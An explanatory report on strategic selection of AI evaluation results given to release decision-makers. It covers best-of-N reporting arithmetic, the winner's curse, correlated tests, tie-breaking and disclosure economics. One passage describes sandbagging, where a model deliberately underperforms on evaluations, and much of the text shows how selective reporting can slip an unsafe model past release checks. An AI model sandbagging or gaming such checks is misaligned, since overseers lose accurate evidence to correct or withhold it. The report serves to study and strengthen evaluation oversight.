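# Strategic selection of the evaluation results reported to those who decide on an AI model's release

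## How a release decision comes to rest on a chosen test result

Strategic selection of evaluation results means choosing which true test results about an AI model to show the people who decide on its release, based on how those results might affect the decision. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The company that builds the model (the developer) usually runs most of the evaluations and writes the report on them. The decision-maker, who may be a chief executive, a safety committee, a board or a regulator, reads the report and approves or blocks the release. A competent team can test the same model in many ways and get different scores, so the developer's choice of what to report can determine whether the model is released. Showing that a developer has influenced a release this way requires different evidence from showing that one could.

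*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the common steps from test to release decision. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as withholding it. If nobody can get the model to do the tasks, the developer infers that it is probably safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this inference holds only if the evaluators drew out everything the model can do, since a half-hearted attempt gives a capable model a low score.

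### Who tests, who writes, who approves

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the current procedure dates from July 2026, when version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. The central document is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months to cover all its publicly deployed models. Anthropic's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, comment on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report after that decision. Their approval is necessary only when the case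 for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model. A model released between two reports has a system card, the technical document that developers publish about a new model. Anthropic must add a risk analysis if it judges the model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. How the company interprets its own test results therefore also affects how much analysis a release receives.

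Anthropic's policy has not named the tests in advance since October 2024, when the company replaced prespecified evaluations with a reasoned case about how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or overstate the danger, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These are good reasons, but the change lets the people who draft the report choose what counts as evidence, and the policy does not require them to choose before they see the results.

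OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, chooses certain test scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through a suite of automated tests with these "indicative thresholds". OpenAI compiles the results, with any remarks on how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The committee can decide that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as trials with human experts. For a model at the level that OpenAI calls High, the committee also reviews a report on safeguards. It then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision under the oversight of a board committee.

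When a model crosses an indicative threshold, the committee's finding still depends on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and that evidence includes how sound the tests were. The committee may therefore discount a worrying score from a test it considers flawed, and it may have learned of the flaw from the same report that gave the score.

Both companies have been revising their rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

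This kind of discretion is common in the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and the researchers often could not tell who had the final say. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after their assessment. The new version is clear about who decides, but looser than the old one about what would stop a release. The old version committed the company to bring risk down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now commits to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and promises a delay only in certain competitive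 situations.

### What goes into a score

A sentence such as "the model solved 40% of the tasks" leaves out most of what produced the number. An evaluation configuration is the full set of testing choices behind a result. A configuration is defensible if a competent evaluator could justify it without referring to the result it gives. Nearly every choice has more than one defensible setting.

| Choice | One defensible setting | Another |
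|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The bare question, as most users would type it | Instructions to reason step by step, as a skilled user would write |
| Tools and software around the model | None, to measure the model alone | Web search and code execution, to match the product |
| Sampling settings | Little randomness, so that others can repeat the test | The randomness that customers get by default |
| Number of attempts | One, as for a casual user | Ten, as for a persistent one |
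| Judge | Human experts, who catch subtle errors | Another AI model, which can mark thousands of answers |
| Scoring rule | Credit only for a complete solution | Partial credit for each correct step |

Six choices with two settings each give 2⁶ = 64 configurations, before anyone varies the tasks. For some of these choices, the two settings can give very different scores for the same model, both accurate. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it scores about 20%. If the evaluator allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

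*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the capabilities of frontier AI systems depend on context, prompting and the tools that others connect to them. A model therefore has no single true score, and the evaluator first has to specify whose use of the model the test should represent.

### Release rules and thresholds

A release rule is the stated condition that reported results must meet before a model is released. The simplest kind sets a threshold, such as releasing the model only if it solves fewer than 50% of the tasks in a test of dangerous capability. Scores of 10% and 49% both meet this condition, but a score of 50% does not. The rule is also incomplete until someone specifies the test configuration, because a model is more likely to stay below 50% with one attempt and no tools than with ten attempts and good software.

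OpenAI partly closes this gap by instructing evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. They are to use the strongest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (the software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work). This rules out many of the weaker configurations in the table, but doesn't settle which scaffold is best or how long the team should spend improving it. OpenAI regards the result of any one-off attempt to draw out a capability as a lower bound on what the model can do.

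OpenAI has also been cautious about uncertain results. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets Californian and European law, the company reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

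Anthropic states its thresholds in words. A model crosses the one for AI research if, among other conditions, it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which no single test score can establish. When Anthropic (2026) explained in February why Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, it conceded that confidently ruling this out called for assessments "more subjective than we would like". Under a rule of this kind, a developer chooses how much weight its report gives to each piece of evidence, as well as how to configure each test.

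### Ties and disagreements

Strategic selection is possible in three situations. The examples below assume that a developer may release a model only if it solves fewer than 50% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test.

Suppose two results tie exactly because a model solves 40 of 100 tasks with each of two prompts, but only the second set of 40 includes the hardest laboratory problems. Both results satisfy the rule. A decision-maker who looks only at the score will act the same way on either, but one who also reads sample answers may be much more worried by the second.

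A result can also leave the decision-maker indifferent between approving and blocking a release. Suppose releasing a safe model is worth 10, releasing a dangerous one is worth −90, and blocking either is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, release has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, which is zero when *p* is 10%. When a result puts *p* at 10%, a recommendation from the developer is enough to settle the decision.

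A statistical tie is a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Suppose the team tests the model twice in the same configuration, each time on 100 freshly drawn tasks, and gets 46% and 52%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much two such results typically differ by chance, is about 7 percentage points, so a 6-point gap could easily be due to chance. Yet the model passes on only one of the two results. With 10,000 tasks in each run, the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points, and the two results would usually be close together.

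More testing does not help when two defensible test configurations give results that differ by more than chance. For example, a model might score 22% on 1,000 tasks with one attempt and no tools, and 71% with ten attempts and a full set of tools. Chance would account for only a few points of that gap. The low score describes what a casual user would get, the high score describes what a persistent attacker would get, and the release threshold lies between them. Which score should count depends on which user matters for the release decision. If the release rule does not specify this, whoever writes the report decides.

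### Which way a developer would lean

A developer that wants to release a model benefits from high scores on tests of usefulness, such as programming or customer support, and low scores on tests of dangerous capability, such as help with weapons, and of harmful behaviour, such as deceiving users. The same change to the test configuration can therefore help the developer's case in one part of a report and hurt it in another. For example, allowing the model ten attempts and good tools will tend to raise both its programming score and its hacking score. A developer selecting for favourable results would allow them when testing programming but not when testing hacking, and could give a respectable reason for each choice. A reader who saw only one of the two tests would notice nothing odd.

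The temptation to report results selectively depends on the consequences of a bad result. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before external release. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that level's standard.

Developers sometimes report results that make a release harder, and they can have self-interested reasons to do so. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that the model met the Critical threshold. A developer that cared only about an easy release would have leaned towards a lower finding. However, news that a model is dangerously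 good at finding security flaws also publicizes its abilities, and an unreported danger that came to light later could harm a company far more than a delay.

### Selection, fraud and honest judgement

Selective reporting means reporting some true results and leaving out others because of what they show. Suppose a developer runs five defensible versions of a dangerous-capability test and gets 38%, 44%, 47%, 53% and 58%. If it reports only the first three because the other two are over the threshold, it has reported selectively, even though every number in the report is accurate. Reporting 30%, a figure that no run produced, would instead be fabrication.

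Training a model on the test corrupts the measurement itself. A model trained on the questions and answers of a programming exam may score 95% on it, and the developer may report that score in full, but the score no longer shows how well the model programs. In sandbagging, the model underperforms on evaluations, which OpenAI defines as responding to them in a way that diverges significantly from performance under real conditions. A developer can publish every result from a sandbagging model and still mislead the decision-maker, because the results mislead the developer too. An audit of unreported runs would expose selective reporting but not sandbagging. OpenAI's remedies for sandbagging are better ways of drawing out what the model can do, or a deliberately high estimate of its ability.

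Honest judgement is much harder to distinguish from selection, because it also involves leaving results out. Evaluators often discard runs, for instance because a tool crashed or the answers had leaked into the prompt. In the example above, leaked answers would be a good reason to drop the run that gave 58%. The omission is honest if the team would have dropped the run for the same reason had it given 30%. Nobody outside the team can observe what it would have done, and the team itself may not know.

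Selection can happen without anyone intending to mislead. People tend to look for mistakes when a result surprises or disappoints them. If a team searches for bugs after every alarming score but accepts every reassuring one, it will correct only the errors that made the model look less safe. Even if each correction is right, the finished report will make the model look safer than if the team had checked every run equally carefully.

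Anthropic disclosed some lapses from the first year of its policy, but an outsider can infer little from them. Some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step). Such omissions tend to lower scores, and a lower score on a dangerous-capability test favours release. But the team had recorded the gaps in its internal report, and the company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. It also finished one round of tests three days late, which it says it did to improve its methods, and replaced the tasks named in its policy with others that it considered a stronger test. All of this is consistent with an honest team short of time. The published account does not give the scores that the omitted techniques or the original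 tasks would have produced, so a reader cannot check whether these choices affected any decision.

### When the decision-maker also wants the release

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the executives who make the final release decision also answer for the company's revenue and its position against competitors. A selective report might mislead them, but they may also want the release as much as the team that ran the tests does.

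Whether selective reporting changes a release decision depends on how much risk the decision-maker will accept. A regulator who puts the benefit of release at 10 and the harm of a disaster at 90 will block any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. A chief executive who agrees about the harm but values the release at 40 will accept a chance of up to 40/(40 + 90), or about 31%. Suppose a selective report suggests a 5% chance of danger and a complete one would suggest 20%. The complete report would lead the regulator to block the model, but the chief executive would still release it. The missing results would change the chief executive's decision only if they raised the estimate above 31%.

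According to Stelling and colleagues, independent oversight in other industries helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. They found little such oversight in the twelve company policies they studied. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit.

Anthropic has some further checks on its release decisions. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and it sends internal criticism to the board and the Trust along with the decision. It must bring in an outside reviewer if the Trust asks for one, or if a report on a "highly capable" model has significant redactions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute for AI governance, describes "highly capable" as a very high bar, though. Outside evaluators and new laws add pressure. Executives also sometimes decide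 against a release. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had held back a model named GPT‑6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

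## How far choosing among noisy results can move a decision: the arithmetic

A developer that runs the same test several times and reports only the best result can get an unsafe model past a release rule by luck alone. How often this works depends on the size of the test, the number of runs and the wording of the rule. For a simple test, the odds are easy to calculate.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 6% of the prompts in a very large pool, and the release rule sets a limit of 5%. The developer tests the model on 200 prompts drawn at random from that pool. The model passes if it gives 10 or fewer unsafe answers (5% of 200), but any pass is a mistake because its true rate is over the limit.

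### One run and ten runs

The model fails on 12 of the 200 prompts on average, but the number varies from draw to draw. The probability of exactly *k* failures is C(200, *k*) × 0.06ᵏ × 0.94²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts out of 200. Adding the probabilities from *k* = 0 to *k* = 10 gives 0.341, so a single run passes about 34% of the time.

Now suppose the developer runs the test ten times, with 200 fresh prompts each time, and reports the run with the fewest failures. The chance that all ten runs fail is (1 − 0.341)¹⁰, or about 0.015, so the chance that at least one passes is about 98%. In general, if one run passes with probability *q*, the chance of at least one pass in *N* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. Two runs raise the chance from 34% to 57%, and five raise it to 88%.

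The result that the developer reports is accurate, but it misleads because the decision-maker cannot see how many evaluations the developer ran. Suppose the decision-maker initially considers a true failure rate of 3% or 6% equally likely. A 3% model passes a single run about 96% of the time, and a 6% model about 34% of the time. If the developer ran one evaluation and the model passed, the chance that it is the unsafe 6% model falls from 50% to 0.34/(0.34 + 0.96), or about 26%. If the developer ran ten and reported the best, a pass leaves the chance at about 50%, since both models nearly always pass at least once in ten runs. A decision-maker who believes there was only one run will therefore estimate the chance at 26% when it should be about 50%.

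### A stricter rule and its cost

A common way to make a release rule stricter is to require that the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, and not just the measured rate, be below 5%. This bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the result. For *x* failures in 200 prompts, it is the rate at which a model would have only a 5% chance of failing *x* times or fewer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses the same bound to limit the errors of AI judges and gives it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*, where *n* is the number of trials.

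The bound is about 4.5% with 4 failures and about 5.2% with 5, so the stricter rule allows at most 4. Adding up the binomial probabilities of 0 to 4 failures gives the 6% model a 0.64% chance of passing one run. The best of ten runs passes with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0064)¹⁰, or about 6%. The developer would need 109 independent runs for an even chance of at least one pass. That is 21,800 prompts, which is feasible when software marks the answers but not when human experts do.

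The same rule blocks many models that are comfortably under the limit:

| True rate of unsafe answers | Up to 10 failures: one run | Up to 10 failures: best of ten | Up to 4 failures: one run | Up to 4 failures: best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (over the limit) | 34% | 98% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 4% | 82% | over 99.9% | 10% | 63% |
| 3% | 96% | over 99.9% | 28% | 96% |
| 2% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
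| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A developer with a 3% model who runs the test once and reports the result will fail 72% of the time. One who secretly runs it ten times and reports the best result will fail only 4% of the time. The stricter rule protects well against the unsafe model, but it gives the developer of a safe model a strong reason to test in secret.

A larger test reduces both kinds of error. With 2,000 prompts, the upper bound stays below 5% for up to 83 failures. The 3% model then passes a single run more than 99% of the time. The 6% model passes a single run less than 0.1% of the time, and at least one of ten runs less than 1% of the time. A larger test helps less without the confidence bound. If the rule only requires 100 or fewer failures out of 2,000, the 6% model passes a single run about 3% of the time, and at least one of ten runs about 27% of the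 time.

### The winner's curse

Selection also distorts the score itself, because the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true value. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that statisticians know the effect well from genetics and clinical trials but have largely neglected it in the evaluation of language models.

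In the 200-prompt example, the measured failure rate has a standard deviation of √(0.06 × 0.94/200), or about 1.7 percentage points. If errors are normally distributed, the best of *N* independent results is better than the true value by κ standard deviations on average, where κ is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten runs, κ is about 1.54, so the lowest of the ten failure rates averages about 3.4%. A reader who saw only this number would think the model was well under the limit.

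A common approximation for κ is √(2 ln *N*). It shows how slowly the advantage grows: going from 10 runs to 1,000 only about doubles it. As Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn, however, the approximation is good only for large *N*. For the small numbers of runs that matter most here, it is much too high:

| Number of runs | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | √(2 ln *N*) |
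|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

Errors on real tests are not exactly normal, but there is still a limit to how much the best result can mislead on average. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) discusses a classical bound for independent, identically distributed errors. For the ten runs here, that bound is about 3.5 points, compared with 2.6 under the normal approximation. The approximation can be far off on small tests where nearly every answer is correct. In three sets of image and medical classifiers, each with eight candidates scored on eight items apiece, it predicted that the best score would be 7.6 to 7.9 points too high, but the true figure was 2.1 to 2.4. Unsafe answers are often rare too, so for a pass-or-fail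 rule it is safer to add up the exact binomial probabilities.

The formula changes when the results come from different evaluation configurations, because the true results may also differ between configurations. In Hu and Tang's model, if *s* is the standard deviation of those true differences and *e* is that of each configuration's own error, the best measured result is better than the average by κ√(*s*² + *e*²). A fraction *e*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of that advantage is luck. Suppose ten configurations have true failure rates that average 6% with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 200 prompts each, the lowest measured rate would average about 3.0%, but the true rate in that configuration would average about 5.2%. The model would be somewhat safer in the configuration the developer chose, but the reported rate would make it seem much safer than it is.

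A release rule produces a winner's curse even when the developer runs only one test, because decision-makers who require a passing result never release models that fail through bad luck. When the 6% model passes a single run, with 10 or fewer failures, its measured failure rate averages about 4.2%.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best. In a preregistered experiment, when the system chose on the same 16 items throughout, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on questions kept out of the selection. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These gaps built up over repeated rounds of selection, so they do not estimate the effect of choosing once among ten runs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found that reporting the winner's score after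 such a search can change the conclusion about whether a tuned system is better than the default one.

On public leaderboards, where the selection is among models, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated that the top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. The largest estimate came from a benchmark with 50 tasks and the smallest from one with 988. The overstatement shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. These estimates cover only luck in the choice of tasks, and private testing and selective reporting would add to the overstatement.

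### When the runs are correlated

Ten runs give the developer ten separate chances only if their errors are independent, and they aren't when every run uses the same 200 prompts. If the model answers without any randomness, all ten runs will give the same result, and the developer gains nothing. With some randomness, the answers vary, but a set of prompts that happens to be easy will be easy in every run. Different configurations tested on the same prompts also share this source of error, and an AI judge that misses a certain kind of unsafe answer will miss it under all of them.

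In a simple model, each run's error is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, and the correlation ρ is the shared fraction of the variance. The expected advantage of the best run is then κ × standard deviation × √(1 − ρ). The chance of a pass is the average of 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ over the possible values of the shared error, with *q* recalculated for each value. The next table shows the results for ten runs of the 6% model, using a normal approximation for the correlated cases.

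| Correlation | Average of the lowest measured rate | At least one run has 10 or fewer failures | At least one run has 4 or fewer failures | All ten runs have 10 or fewer failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 98% | 6% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 4.2% | 80% | 4.5% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 5.2% | 53% | 1.9% | 18% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 34% | 0.6% | 34% |

Correlation between runs makes it harder to find one lucky pass, but much easier to get ten passes in a row. A developer who reports ten passes appears to have strong evidence. If the runs were independent, an unsafe model would pass all ten about once in 47,000 attempts. At a correlation of 0.5, it would do so about once in 31. A decision-maker who insists on many passing results therefore needs to know how strongly those results are correlated.

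Viakhirev and colleagues measured the benefit of testing all configurations on the same questions when a developer selects the highest-scoring one. They tested one language model in eight configurations, combining two levels of randomness, prompts with and without worked examples, and instructions with and without step-by-step reasoning. They then simulated a developer who has 64 test questions and reports the highest score. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the reported score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each configuration got eight questions of its own, the gap was 18.9 points, partly because each answered fewer questions and partly because their errors were independent. With a fixed number of questions, using the same ones for every configuration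 is therefore clearly better for an honest comparison, while splitting them up would inflate the reported score more.

### Many tests, one release

*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) examines the danger of several tests making the same mistake. In one example, a developer has 500 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), only 10 of which are good enough to release. A checkpoint must pass all 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark wrongly passes a bad checkpoint 30% of the time and wrongly fails a good one 5% of the time.

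If the benchmarks erred independently, a bad checkpoint would pass all 12 with probability 0.3¹², about one in two million, and the developer could expect practically no false releases among the 490 bad checkpoints. Pollanen assumes that the benchmarks share some weaknesses, so a flaw that escapes one is more likely to escape the others. A developer who assumes a correlation of 0.2 would expect 0.4 false releases, but if the correlation is really 0.4, the expected number is 4.3. About 94% of the checkpoints that pass all 12 benchmarks would be good under the developer's assumption, but only about 62% under the true correlation.

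Pollanen's correlation describes hidden scores among good checkpoints and, separately, among bad ones. A developer can't read it off an ordinary table of benchmark results, where some of the correlation arises because better models do better on everything. To estimate it, the developer needs checkpoints it already knows to be good or bad. The figures show how much can depend on this correlation, which few readers of a safety report would think to ask for. They are calculated from assumed error rates, so they don't show how often real release processes go wrong.

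A developer who chooses the benchmarks can also select results by filling a suite with close variants of one test, since a model that passes one variant will probably pass the rest. A report of 12 passes would then be accurate but provide far less evidence than 12 passes on independent tests.

Here too, stricter requirements reject more good checkpoints. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, requiring all 12 passes rejects 38% of the good checkpoints. Accepting 11 out of 12 rejects only 14%, but raises the expected number of false releases from 0.4 to 2.3. Adding tests is inefficient when they are strongly correlated. In another of Pollanen's examples, with 100 bad candidates for every good one, a developer who wants 99% of released models to be good needs 8 tests if they are independent, but 5,182 if their correlation is 0.5. Those 5,182 tests would also reject more than nine in ten of the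 good models.

### Why small tests produce ties

A test with 200 prompts can give only 201 different scores, and most of them are very unlikely for any one model. Two independent runs of the 6% model have the same number of failures about 8% of the time. That rises to about 28% with 20 prompts and falls to about 3% with 2,000. When a developer compares dozens of candidates on a few tasks, ties for first place are almost unavoidable.

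Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) found such ties in *Task-CoEvolve*, while searching for better software to put around a language model. Each search generated 60 candidates. In a version of the experiment that scored every candidate on the same eight examples, 13 to 16 of the 60 shared the top score. The researchers normally chose the earliest of the tied candidates, and these choices averaged 45.2% on separate test questions. Choosing the latest instead gave 41.8%. There were only three searches, so chance may explain much of the difference, but the tied candidates were not interchangeable.

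A tie can also look like agreement between tests when every option has failed. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, gave AI agents three possible actions for recovering from a failed task and tried each once. For one model, two independent rounds picked the same set of best actions 85% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded only 1.4% of the time in later trials. In every match, all three actions had failed in both rounds. Similarly, if a model scores zero on a test of dangerous capabilities in five configurations, the developer may present this as five results that agree, though it could equally mean that all five configurations were too weak to draw the capability out.

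More runs will usually separate tied results, but it can take a great many. With the method that Xu, Yang and colleagues studied, 128 runs per action were almost always enough to confirm a winner that led by 40 percentage points, but 512 were almost never enough when the lead was 6 points. No amount of testing can reliably establish that two options are exactly equal, because a difference too small to detect may always remain.

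### Who breaks the tie

In the 200-prompt example, a model with exactly 10 failures has a score equal to the limit. If a decision-maker is indifferent at that point, the outcome depends on who or what breaks the tie. The 6% model gets exactly 10 failures in about 11% of runs, so the choice of rule makes a noticeable difference:

| How to treat exactly 10 failures | 6% model passes one run | 6% model passes in the best of ten |
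|---|---|---|
| Developer decides, and wants the release | 34% | 98% |
| Rule fixed in advance | 34% or 23%, depending on the rule | 98% or 93% |
| Coin toss for each run | 29% | 97% |
| Always against release | 23% | 93% |

Breaking ties against release lowers the chance of a mistaken approval in a single run from 34% to 23%. It lowers the 3% model's chance of passing only slightly, from 96% to 92%. However, no rule for ties gives much protection against a developer who can secretly run the test ten times. Even if a coin toss settles ties, every tied run gives such a developer another chance to pass.

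Two results with the same score can still differ in content. For example, one configuration's 10 failures might all be mildly rude answers, while another's 10 include working instructions for a poison. A developer who can choose freely will report the rude answers. A fixed rule, such as reporting the configuration that comes first in the test plan, removes this choice if the developer writes the plan before seeing any results. A random draw also removes the choice and doesn't depend on the plan's order, but it will still pick the milder set half the time. Someone other than the developer has to make the draw or be able to check it, because otherwise the developer could repeat it until it picks the milder set. A rule that breaks ties against release would count the result that includes the poison instructions.

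A fixed rule can itself be biased. In research on recommender systems, which rank items such as films for a user, *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (2026) describes a family of programs that put the correct item first in the list of candidates. If a system gives every item the same score and the program breaks ties by list order, the correct item ranks first and the system appears to work perfectly. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) reports a similar problem in choosing which fifth of 3,376 frames of driving data to analyze more closely. So many frames had the same score that the tie-breaking rule determined 52% of the selection. In a related comparison, breaking ties by row order made two independent systems seem to agree, because both picked the same early frames.

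The way ties are handled can also decide whether an improvement is statistically significant. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), making an AI judge less random appeared to raise its accuracy by a statistically significant 2.9 points under one rule for votes that split two against two, but the change was not significant under another rule. But the choice does not always matter. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of AI answers, the median tie rate was 21% for closely matched models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compared dropping these ties, splitting them equally and counting them against one side. Under all three, the gaps between such models stayed small and separating them took thousands of votes.

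*Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) recommends reporting how common ties are, stating the tie-breaking rule, and giving the result under a second rule or the average over all possible orders. A developer who does this shows how much the result depends on the rule. A decision-maker can also keep the existing model unless its replacement qualifies. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) studies a release rule of this kind and measures how often it lets through harmful upgrades and how often it lets through safe ones. Keeping the existing model by default settles the ties that reach the decision-maker, but if the developer reports only one of two tied results, the decision-maker will not know there was a tie.

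## Economic models of a developer who chooses what to reveal

Reporting the best of ten runs misleads a decision-maker who takes the reported score at face value. Economists have mostly studied one who knows that the developer wants approval and interprets the report accordingly. Their models usually concern sellers, prosecutors or drug companies, but the same roles apply to AI. A "sender" with a stake in the outcome (here the developer) supplies evidence, and a "receiver" (the decision-maker) acts on it. How much the developer can gain depends on whether it controls only the publication of a result, the design of the test, or the number of tests it runs in private.

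### Publishing or withholding a result

Suppose a developer tests a model and obtains a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally likely. The decision-maker knows the test took place. The developer can publish the grade or stay silent, but cannot publish a false grade. The decision-maker then estimates the grade and allows a wider release when the estimate is higher.

Suppose developers' evaluation grades are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and the decision-maker estimates the grade of any developer that doesn't publish one. If every developer stayed silent, the estimate would be the average, 3, so a developer with a 4 or a 5 would do better by publishing. Once those developers publish, the silent ones must have a 1, 2 or 3, and the estimate for them falls to 2. A developer with a 3 then gains by publishing, which lowers the estimate to 1.5, so a developer with a 2 publishes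 as well. Only a developer with a 1 has nothing to gain, and the decision-maker correctly infers its grade from its silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate papers in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

Unravelling may never start if the decision is yes or no. Suppose the decision-maker approves any model with an estimated grade of at least 2.5. If every developer stays silent, the estimate is 3 and every model passes, including those graded 1 or 2, so no developer has a reason to publish. The decision-maker can prevent this by blocking any model whose developer stays silent. Developers whose models grade 3 or better will then publish, and the decision-maker will be right to block the rest. The unravelling argument therefore depends on a decision-maker who treats silence as bad news even when the average model would deserve approval.

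It also needs a decision-maker who knows what results exist. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that managers can keep bad news from investors who are unsure whether the managers have any news. In the example, suppose there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, and a developer that didn't run it can't prove that. The silent developers now include those with untested models, whose average grade would be 3, as well as those with bad grades. Developers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the others publish, and the decision-maker's best estimate of a silent developer's grade is about 2.6. This doubt helps the developers with bad grades and hurts those that really have no result. If the chance of a test rises to 90%, only developers with a 1 hide their results, and the estimate for a silent developer falls to about 1.7.

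In AI evaluation, decision-makers are usually unsure which versions of a test the developer ran. They may know a model's score on a test of hacking ability without knowing that the developer also ran the test with ten attempts and better tools. The report then has no obvious gap to make them suspicious.

A public list of tests would restore the suspicion, but it could also discourage testing. Herresthal (2020), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, describes two earlier models of this trade-off. In Dahm and colleagues' model, requiring companies to register trials while letting them choose whether to publish the results can lead to full transparency, but it gives them less reason to run trials. In Matthews and Postlewaite's model, a seller who must disclose any test of product quality doesn't test, and buyers believe the seller's claim not to know the quality. When disclosure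 is voluntary, the seller tests and publishes good results, so buyers learn more.

### Designing the test

A developer can also influence the decision without withholding anything, by choosing a test likely to give a convenient result. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied a sender who picks the test before anyone knows the result. The sender and the receiver, who makes the decision, start with the same probability estimates. The receiver sees which test the sender chose, learns the true result, updates the estimates by Bayes's rule and then acts.

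Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30% and convicts if it reaches 50%. A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

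The same reasoning applies to a model release. Suppose the developer and the decision-maker both think a model has a 70% chance of being safe, and the decision-maker approves only at 90% confidence or more. This threshold fits a decision-maker who values releasing a safe model at 1, releasing an unsafe one at −9 and blocking a release at 0. Without a test, the decision-maker blocks the model. With a perfect test, the developer wins approval 70% of the time.

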